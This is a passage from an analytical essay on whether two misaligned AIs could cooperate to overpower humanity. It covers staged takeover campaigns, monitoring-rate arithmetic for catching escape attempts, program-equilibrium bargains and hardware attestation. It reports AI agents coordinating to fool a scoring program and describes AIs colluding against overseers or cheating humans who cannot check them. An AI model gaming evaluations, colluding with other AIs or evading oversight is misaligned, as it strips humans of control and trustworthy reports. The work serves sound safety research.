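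The agents also weren't competing with one another. A method of fooling the scoring program would have helped every agent that used it, and one agent's success didn't lower another's score. None of them could have gained by getting rid of its partners, so they didn't face the temptation that A and B do. Their help for one another near the end of their runs is therefore weak evidence about how rivals would act if only one of them could keep the prize.

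Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time on 12 July, probably because of something outside their control. So they never won and never had to decide what to do after winning.

The findings have limits. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators could not run the main research model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although instances of Sol had joined the attack. METR did not catch Sol lying, but could not rule out that Sol's summaries were misleading.

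A closer test would give agents from different developers opposing goals, offer a prize that one agent could keep only by excluding the others, and let the agents inform on each other for a reward. The July incident shows that some current agents can organise themselves when their interests coincide, and that a developer's attempt to keep them apart can fail.

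## One decisive strike or a long campaign

AI A and AI B could overpower humans in a single attack or gain control over many years. A longer campaign gives each AI more chances to watch the other and punish it for breaking their agreement. Warnings about losing control of AI cover both possibilities. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios ranging from a single system that turns hostile after seeming cooperative to a gradual surrender of control as AIs replace people throughout society.

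### The decisive strike

Bostrom's treacherous turn can be a single strike that an AI prepares in secret and launches only when people can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about promises from a young AI is consistent with this scenario.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that are bad in sum. In her analysis, a decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent AI that has the wrong goals. It spreads quickly because factories, markets and power grids are all connected, and nothing slows it down. Each computer the AI acquires makes it better at acquiring more.

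### The slow course

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought failure would probably look different. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes AIs that pursue whatever people can easily measure. An automated police force, for example, might reduce complaints by suppressing them. People would grow richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone badly wrong. In the second half of his account, some AIs want influence for its own sake. They gain it by being useful, until so much depends on them that people could not recover if many automated systems failed together.

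Kasirzadeh's alternative to the decisive view is accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers a collapse. She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, after years of fake news, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

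Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AIs. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, which gives both some reason to serve people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. If AIs did the work instead, strikes would lose their force, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Firms and states that refused to replace people with AIs would lose to those that did.

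People have had some leverage over institutions because those institutions would continue to need them. AI could remove that need, as a tractor removes a farmer's need for an ox, without anyone breaking a promise.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these slow scenarios leave out resistance. Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes matters worse, but not the strikes, political movements and conflicts that could slow or reverse the process. The objection is strongest for the early years, when people could still strike or vote a government out. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection by arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. States that restrained AI would also face a prisoner's dilemma, because each could gain an advantage by dropping its own restraints while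 the others kept theirs.

The main scenarios combine three features in different ways: how fast events unfold, how many AIs are involved, and whether any of them wants control. The speed of a scenario does not determine the other two.

| Scenario | Speed | AIs that end up in control | Do they seek control? | Do they need an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI quickly becomes superintelligent and seizes power | Fast | One | Yes | No |
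| Several AIs become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth into sectors | Fast | Several | Yes, in order to produce more | Yes |
| One AI pulls ahead in an economy already full of AIs | Slow | One | Yes | No |
| AIs that want influence stop obeying during a crisis | Slow | Many | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Institutions gradually stop depending on people | Slow | Many | Not necessarily | No |

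A and B's bargain is closest to the second row. In the last row, there is no bargain to break and no conspiracy for an informer to reveal, so rivalry among the AIs would not protect people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional. It recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

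A gradual loss of control could still leave the world divided between A and B. Neither would have promised to share it, but each would face the same temptation to take the rest.

### Catching a short plot and a long one

Suppose developers check one in every thousand of an AI's actions. If the AI needs only five forbidden actions to escape from its developer's computers, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of avoiding every check. If it needs a thousand, that chance falls to about 37 per cent. A long campaign is therefore easier to catch, provided the checker can recognise a harmful action and respond in time. An AI that carried out all thousand within a minute might escape before anyone read the alert.

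The checker may have to be an AI too. Some people who work on AI safety worry that only a superintelligent AI could stop another one. People would then need several superintelligent AIs to guard each other, but if they were strong enough to stop any one of them, they could take over by all working together. Human safety would depend on the AIs being unable to make or keep a bargain like A and B's.

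This is plausible but not certain. People may be able to block the plans of an AI only slightly more capable than they are, with help from weaker AIs they trust. A far more capable AI could use a plan nobody had anticipated, or one people wouldn't recognise even as it happened. In that case, there is more reason to rely on other superintelligent AIs, but also more danger that they will collude.

### A campaign in five stages

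Suppose A and B take control in five stages. The stakes in the table below multiply their usual payoffs, so in stage 4 each gets 30 points if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 50.

| Stage | What A and B do | Stakes | What a cheated partner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secretly share information | 1 | Stop sharing |
| 2 | Earn money and buy computing power | 2 | Withdraw its help or warn humans |
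| 3 | Make companies and governments depend on them | 4 | Withdraw its help or warn humans |
| 4 | Take control of power stations and weapons | 10 | Warn humans, if they can still act |
| 5 | Divide the world's land and energy | 40 | Fight, if it still can |

The early stages let A and B observe each other when a breach would do little damage. If B keeps money in stage 2 that it should have shared, it gains 4 points. A can respond by defecting in stage 3, and B then loses 8 points if they would otherwise have cooperated in that stage.

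But if both know that stage 5 is the last, this arrangement fails by backward induction, and each gets 57 points instead of 171.

That calculation assumes the campaign continues after a betrayal. Suppose instead that A and B still need each other's help, so any betrayal in the first four stages ends the campaign and neither earns anything afterward. In stage 4, A would get 50 points by betraying B. If it cooperates, it gets 30 points and then 40 from the fight in stage 5, for a total of 70. A therefore waits, and so does B, which means they can work together through four stages even though both expect to fight in the fifth.

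With these payoffs, waiting in stage 4 is worthwhile if the final stakes are at least twice those of stage 4. The threat to end the campaign is credible if each expects the other to stop, since neither can finish alone. But B would also lose its chance at the final prize by ending it, so B might prefer to forgive A and carry on.

This changes once one of them can complete the campaign alone. If A could do so after stage 4, it would get 50 points by betraying B in that stage and another 200 by taking everything in stage 5. A's final move against B would then come before the campaign against humans was over.

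Backward induction is weaker if A and B don't know which stage is the last. Suppose both follow grim trigger and know of no limit on the number of stages. If the stakes stay the same, they can cooperate as long as they always expect at least a 50 per cent chance of another stage. If the stakes double each time, 25 per cent is enough, because the chance of another stage multiplied by the growth in stakes has to be at least a half. It is easier to sustain cooperation in a campaign that keeps growing, since there is always more to lose by cheating now.

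The growth must eventually stop, because there is only one world to divide. Suppose that after stage 5, A and B would keep dealing with each other forever at the stakes of stage 1. At d = 0.9, a player who loses that later cooperation gives up at most 18 points. Attacking a cooperating partner gains 20 points in stage 4 and 80 in stage 5. If A no longer needs B's help, cooperation can therefore break down in stage 4, even though their dealings have no last round.

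### Starting small

Small early stakes can also help partners learn whom to trust. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long partnership in which neither side knows the other's type and they decide together how much to put at stake. They start small and raise the stakes as they learn about each other. The stakes rise and the types separate faster when both sides are uncertain than when only one is. A related paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that two trustworthy partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are at first.

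This works only if untrustworthy partners reveal themselves while the stakes are small. Suppose one AI in four is reliable and the rest are selfish. A reliable AI dislikes exploiting a partner that has kept its word, so the 5 points for defecting alone are worth only 2 to it. It also doesn't want to be exploited, and in a one-shot game it cooperates only if it thinks its partner is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. With one reliable AI in four, everyone defects.

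Now suppose the AIs split the same deal into two stages, with stakes of 5 and then 6. Reliable AIs cooperate in the first stage and continue only with partners that did the same. A selfish AI earns 16 points on average if it defects in the first stage, and 15.75 if it pretends to be reliable and defects in the second. It therefore defects in the first, which shows its partner that it is selfish. A reliable AI does better by cooperating in the first stage, for an average of 12.75 points instead of 12.25, because it may find another reliable AI to cooperate with in the second.

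If the second stage had stakes of 10, the selfish AI would get 23.75 points by pretending and 20 by defecting at once. Good conduct in the first stage would no longer show that a partner is reliable. If the second stage had lower stakes than the first, a reliable AI would not gain enough from finding a good partner to risk cooperating. In this example, sorting works only if the second stage's stakes are between 1 and 1.25 times those of the first.

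In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) similarly propose that the stakes in a two-round prisoner's dilemma should be larger in the second round than in the first, "but not too much larger". In their experiment, players could choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds.

The stakes in A and B's campaign rise much faster than this. They at least double at every stage and quadruple at the last one, so a selfish B has good reason to behave well until late in the campaign. Raising the stakes from 1 to 40 in steps of 20 per cent would take about 20 steps. A selfish AI might still pretend for longer than in the two-stage example, because it could look further ahead. A and B may also not be able to choose the steps. They could divide a sum of money into small payments, but control of an army may pass from humans to AIs all at once.

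Gradual steps can help even when both sides know each other's aims. Suppose a supplier builds a machine that only one customer can use. Once it is finished, the customer can refuse to pay more than a fraction of its cost, so the supplier never builds it. *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) shows that a supplier who would invest nothing in a single step may be willing to invest gradually. A and B could likewise exchange power stations and factories a few at a time, or hand them in steps to an AI they built together.

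### Would they know which stage was the last?

The clearest sign of a last stage would be that humans could no longer recover. Christiano expects the incentives of influence-seeking AIs to change at that point, so that they would stop cooperating with human institutions and compete for influence over whatever came afterwards. He thinks this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because people would be most vulnerable then.

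The last stage could be easy to recognise in a crisis, but it might be harder to recognise in a gradual handover. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from reversing the decision. The handover would not become irreversible with the addition of any one worker. Military leaders might learn that it was irreversible only when they gave an order and nobody obeyed.

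A and B could have the same difficulty. A may have to disobey humans openly to find out for certain whether they can still shut it down, and if they can, its disobedience would ruin the plan. The two AIs could also draw different conclusions from different evidence. If A runs the power stations and knows that humans have lost control of them, it may see that the last stage has come while B still thinks they need each other. A could then attack before B was ready. If A were wrong, humans might defeat both of them.

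Even a mistaken belief about the end can lead to an attack. Suppose the stakes this year are eight times normal, the AIs expect ordinary years to follow, and d is 0.9. If A were sure that B would cooperate, it would cooperate too. But if A thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that B will attack this year, it does better to attack first. B may have the same fear. Neither needs to believe that this is the last stage, only to suspect that the other might believe it.

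Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. He argues that if people expect AI to reach a decisive threshold soon, this could similarly cause upheaval before anyone reaches it. People who thought they were about to lose control might try to shut AIs down early. A and B would therefore have reason to hide how close they were to winning, which would make it harder for each to judge the other's position.

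Readers of Christiano's essay disagreed about whether AIs would need binding promises to act together at this point. One argued that the most influential AIs would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would police one another. By analogy, the world's leaders could all launch coups at once, but this seems unlikely unless they can make commitments that still bind them afterwards. Another reader replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without strong commitments. The Chinese case suggests that an old order can collapse without an agreement about what will replace it, but the warlords went on to fight one another, so it gives no reason to expect the victors to share peacefully.

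A takeover could also succeed in some countries and fail in others. In the same discussion, one reader imagined AIs controlling the United States and China while people in Japan kept control of their own AIs and armed forces. If either A or B then attacked the other, the surviving human states could help the victim or exploit the fighting, so dividing the conquered territory would not yet be a final move.

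## Transparency and verified commitment in place of reputation

If AI A can eliminate AI B in a single move, B can't punish the attack, and A's past good conduct doesn't show what A will do now. B would be safer if it could examine A beforehand and see whether A would attack. Game theorists have studied an extreme version of this, in which each player can read everything that determines the other's choice.

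Suppose A and B each write a computer program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. They play only once, with the usual payoffs. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both do so, each gets 3 points. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, so A gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, because neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

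In the ordinary game, A gains by defecting because B's move stays the same. Here, if A switches to a program that defects, B's move changes too. The punishment comes in the same round as the breach, so the players don't need to expect to play again. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) traces the idea to the 1980s and warns that it is fragile, because AIs that do different jobs will have different code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even a programmer's comment, which has no effect on what a program does, is enough to make one copy defect against another. A and B could agree on a list of acceptable programs, but they would have to decide in advance which programs to trust,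 and the programs couldn't judge an unfamiliar one for themselves.

### Programs that look for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's rules of proof never prove anything false.

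It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the way they work. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a system of proof can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The argument has four steps:

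1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose a proof of it exists.
2. Each FairBot could then prove that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate and the statement would be true.
3. The proof system can work this out from the two programs' code, so it can show that the statement would be true if it were provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

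The argument depends only on what the two programs do, so programs written in different languages can still cooperate. A real program has to stop searching eventually, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if the program searches long enough.

Small changes to the rule can reverse the outcome. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, although their rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's, by the same reasoning that makes two FairBots cooperate, with the moves swapped. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out that when this program meets FairBot, it cooperates while FairBot defects, so it gets nothing. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make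 opposite moves, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely get 5 points instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but exploits any program that always cooperates. An AI that reasoned this way could keep its bargain with another AI and still cheat humans who trusted it without being able to check.

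*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that proofs may be difficult or impossible when the other program is a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a simpler program that doesn't need them. One version cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on. After 99 nested simulations on average, one cooperates outright, and every program in the chain copies it. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, since the programs in effect play a repeated game in simulation before making one real move.

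| Program | Against the same program written differently | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's exact-copy program | Both defect | Exploits it | Both defect |
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Exploits it | Both defect |
| Oesterheld's simulation program | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Defects 99% of the time |

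Simulation gets harder with three players because each program would have to run two others, each of which would usually run two more, so the simulations would multiply faster than they stopped. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. Their method also relies on programs being unable to detect when they are being simulated.

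### Who could read whom

Yudkowsky (who helped write the FairBot paper) and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that superintelligent AIs could bind each other in a similar way, by reading each other's minds to check how the other would decide. They think humans couldn't take part because, even if an AI could bind itself, people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake.

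They compare the problem to buying an $8,000 used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't tell should buy only if the car has at least an 80 per cent chance of working. Some dealers are honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else. In the same way, A might keep its word to B, which can examine A, but not to humans.

The AI could offer people tools for reading its mind, but they couldn't be sure the tools worked. It could help build safeguards, but an AI clever enough to design good ones could also make them easy to bypass. People would also have to predict what the AI would want once it became far more capable, which is harder than finding out whether it means to keep its promise today.

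Yudkowsky and Soares make a better case about humans than about superintelligent AIs. They acknowledge that real AIs probably wouldn't run on proofs, which the FairBot work uses as a simple substitute for reasoning in general. A real AI would have to predict another mind that was also trying to predict it, might be equally complex, and might have hidden part of its plans.

Both AIs would also need to be able to read each other. If A can read B but B can't read A, B can't make its cooperation depend on A's. B can cooperate anyway and let A exploit it, or defect, in which case A will see this and defect too. So if A became much more capable than B, B would be in much the same position as the humans.

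### An AI that both of them build

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a practical way around the dilemma, in which the two AIs could jointly build a third and give it power in small portions until it could carry out the deal itself. They compare this to two rulers who cement an alliance by marrying and having a child, although rulers can't design the child or know in detail how it will think.

Suppose A and B each hold 50 per cent of the world's power and each transfers it to a new AI one percentage point at a time. If B stops after A's latest transfer, B gets ahead by only one point. After 17 transfers each, the new AI holds 34 per cent and A and B hold 33 per cent each, so the AI is stronger than either and can begin to enforce the agreement.

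Small steps limit what B can gain by stopping, but they don't protect A and B from a hidden flaw in the new AI. If A had secretly designed the new AI to favour theorems over forests, it would have reason to treat the two equally until it was strong enough to overpower B. A and B therefore both still have to understand the design, though a system built for this purpose could be much easier to understand than either of them.

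In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, American and Chinese AIs also design a successor together. Their governments accept it as the enforcer of a peace treaty, but it serves the aims of the AIs that designed it. Humans are still in charge when the two AIs make their bargain, so humans can give the new system computers and authority. Without that human support, A and B would have to give up power that each had already won. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that two AIs could check a joint design well enough to trust it.

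### What they would have to check

Before A could rely on B's program in a final move, it would have to establish that:

- the program B has shown is the one that controls B's actions;
- A can predict from that program what B will do after the victory;
- B will not change the program or replace itself with another AI before then.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the problem of control with two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. A robot's program may output "cooperate" while its hand presses the "defect" button. Reading the other robot's code therefore protects a player only if something guarantees that the program controls the hand.

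Hardware attestation can provide part of that guarantee. A chip contains a secret key that its owner isn't supposed to be able to extract. The chip uses the key to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and A can compare this with the fingerprint of the program B has shown. Some data-centre processors already offer this.

But a valid signature shows only what one chip has loaded. B could run a different AI on computers that A doesn't know about, or give the approved program new instructions. A also has to trust whoever made the chip and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key. Companies can rely on an outside manufacturer, but after a takeover B might own the chip factory, and A would then have little reason to trust the signatures.

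Predicting B's conduct is harder, because B's program is likely to be a neural network with very many weights, and A can know every weight and still be unable to predict what B will do. Interpretability researchers try to work out from the weights how a network produces its behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues hope that these methods will eventually let agents predict one another, but say that much work remains to get from toy programs to large language models.

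A could instead test B in many invented situations. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this deters B only if B can't tell the real situation from a test. Otherwise B could behave well in every test and attack when it recognised the real opportunity, so A would have to fool B with a fake victory over humanity. Duclaux and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other observes, the equilibria in which each submits a single program have the same outcomes as the ordinary game, which for A and B means mutual attack.

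Even a correct prediction can go out of date. Attestation could reveal that B had changed its program, but perhaps only after B had used the new one to attack. A chip that could run only B's original program would be safer, but it would prevent B from improving itself, and B could still build a separate AI that had promised nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made when they were four. Similarly, a more capable version of B might not feel bound by a promise its earlier self made sincerely.

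As of 2026, attestation can help identify a program on a particular chip, but neither attestation nor interpretability can establish how a misaligned AI would behave after seizing power. These limits may not apply to future AIs, but an agreement between AIs like today's would have to rest on much weaker evidence than FairBot has.

### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs that had only partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that this information removed. Each program cooperated if it was sure enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

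When the programs required 80 per cent confidence and got their information from their opponents' behaviour, every equilibrium at 47 per cent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed 14 per cent transparency, while those that required certainty needed full transparency.

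These thresholds depend on the eight programs and shouldn't be applied to real AIs. But they suggest that two AIs might not need to read each other perfectly unless a mistake would lose them nearly everything, as it could in a final move. They also give developers a reason to limit what their AIs can learn about one another, since AIs may cooperate by colluding against people.

The more B stands to lose if it is attacked while keeping its word, the more accurately A must predict B's move to make cooperating worthwhile for B. Suppose A predicts B's move correctly with probability r and then makes the move it predicted. Cooperating is at least as good for B as breaking its word if r is at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent, the same threshold as for two AIs that may reason alike. If B would lose 15 points, instead of scoring 0, when attacked while keeping its word, r has to be at least 91 per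 cent.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Early attempts to read an opponent's code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. The top three programs ignored the code and played randomly.

Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 human-written strategies for repeated prisoner's dilemmas and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code.

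That is above the 71 per cent in the calculation but below the 91 per cent needed when B has more to lose. The comparison overstates the models' ability, because the people who wrote these strategies weren't trying to hide a plan to defect. Models were also less accurate when a strategy included random choices. And all of these programs were ordinary code, which is far easier to read than a neural network's weights.

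Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs as A and B. The agents played ten matches of ten rounds each and could rewrite their programs between matches. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match. In later matches, they relied more on the opponent's past moves and came to resemble tit-for-tat. Code meant to mislead was common only among agents instructed to deceive, and it didn't help them do much better than their opponents.

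The experiment shows that language models can write and respond to readable strategies. But repetition gave the agents an easier way to enforce cooperation, and they soon turned to it. The experiment did not test whether they would rely on each other's code in a game played only once.

Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. Nine strategies, each a short document, took turns deciding whether to share a sum equally with another strategy or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and worked out what the deciding strategy would do. A strategy that shared only with those that would share with it came first. The one that always kept everything came last, because only the one that always shared would share with it.

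This suggests that conditional cooperation doesn't require formal proofs if a capable reader can interpret the other side's intentions. But Claude applied each document as written, so no strategy could promise one thing and do another. Glass's tournament therefore had built in the guarantee that A and B would find hardest to get.

### Is transparency the only way?

Transparency and verified commitment are not the only things that could bind A and B in a final move, but the alternatives are demanding. One is a lasting balance of power, which keeps the move from being final but requires each AI to remain able to hurt the other after an attack.

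An AI with nothing to fear from breaking a promise could still keep it because of an inner motive, such as a dislike of cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares think people keep promises even when it doesn't benefit them because a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an instinct that applied only when reputation mattered. They doubt that training would give an AI the same dislike. But language models learn from human writing, and some of them cooperate in the last round of laboratory games. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, but they expect this to stop as AIs become superintelligent, a prediction nobody can test yet.

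The motive would also have to be strong enough. With the usual payoffs, a dislike of cheating worth more than 2 points would stop A from attacking a partner that keeps its word, but if the stakes were 40 times higher, it would have to be worth more than 80 points. Even two honourable AIs might attack if each feared that the other wasn't honourable, so they would still need evidence about each other's motives. That evidence might come from records of how their developers had trained them, without either AI reading the other's mind.

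Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a theory of disarmament for a game that will be played only once, such as a nuclear war. Before the game, the players take turns giving up some of their options, and each continues because this leads the other to continue. Each player must be able to see every step the other takes, and the steps must be ordered so that neither has a reason to stop.

Such an order doesn't always exist, and determining whether one does can take a great deal of computation. For A and B, though, checking that a missile or a power station is gone could be much easier than checking what an AI intends. This is still a form of verified commitment, but it limits what B can do and doesn't require A to predict what B will choose. It fails if B can hide weapons or quickly rebuild them.

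The remaining possibility is that similar agents will reason alike. Douglas Hofstadter, who called this superrationality in the 1980s, argued that two equally rational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best when both choose it. Barasz and colleagues quote J. V. Howard's comparison of such players to two good students, who must get the same result when they do the same sum.

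Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that whether A should accept this argument depends on which theory of rational choice it follows. Under causal decision theory, A considers only what its choice causes, which favours defection. Under evidential decision theory, A can also treat its own choice as a sign of what B will do, so A should cooperate if the two are similar enough.

An AI's training affects which of these theories its behaviour resembles. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common type of learning system behaved more as causal decision theory recommends, while other methods produced behaviour closer to evidential decision theory. Two similar AIs could therefore both defect because they had learned to reason the same way. Superrationality secures the bargain only if A and B are similar, both treat that similarity as a reason to cooperate, and each is confident that the other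 does too.

This is most plausible for copies of one model that work for different owners, since they may have conflicting instructions but will tend to reason alike. They may also know they are copies even if they cannot read each other's weights. A and B have different goals and may come from different developers, so they would probably have to examine each other closely to find out whether they reason alike.
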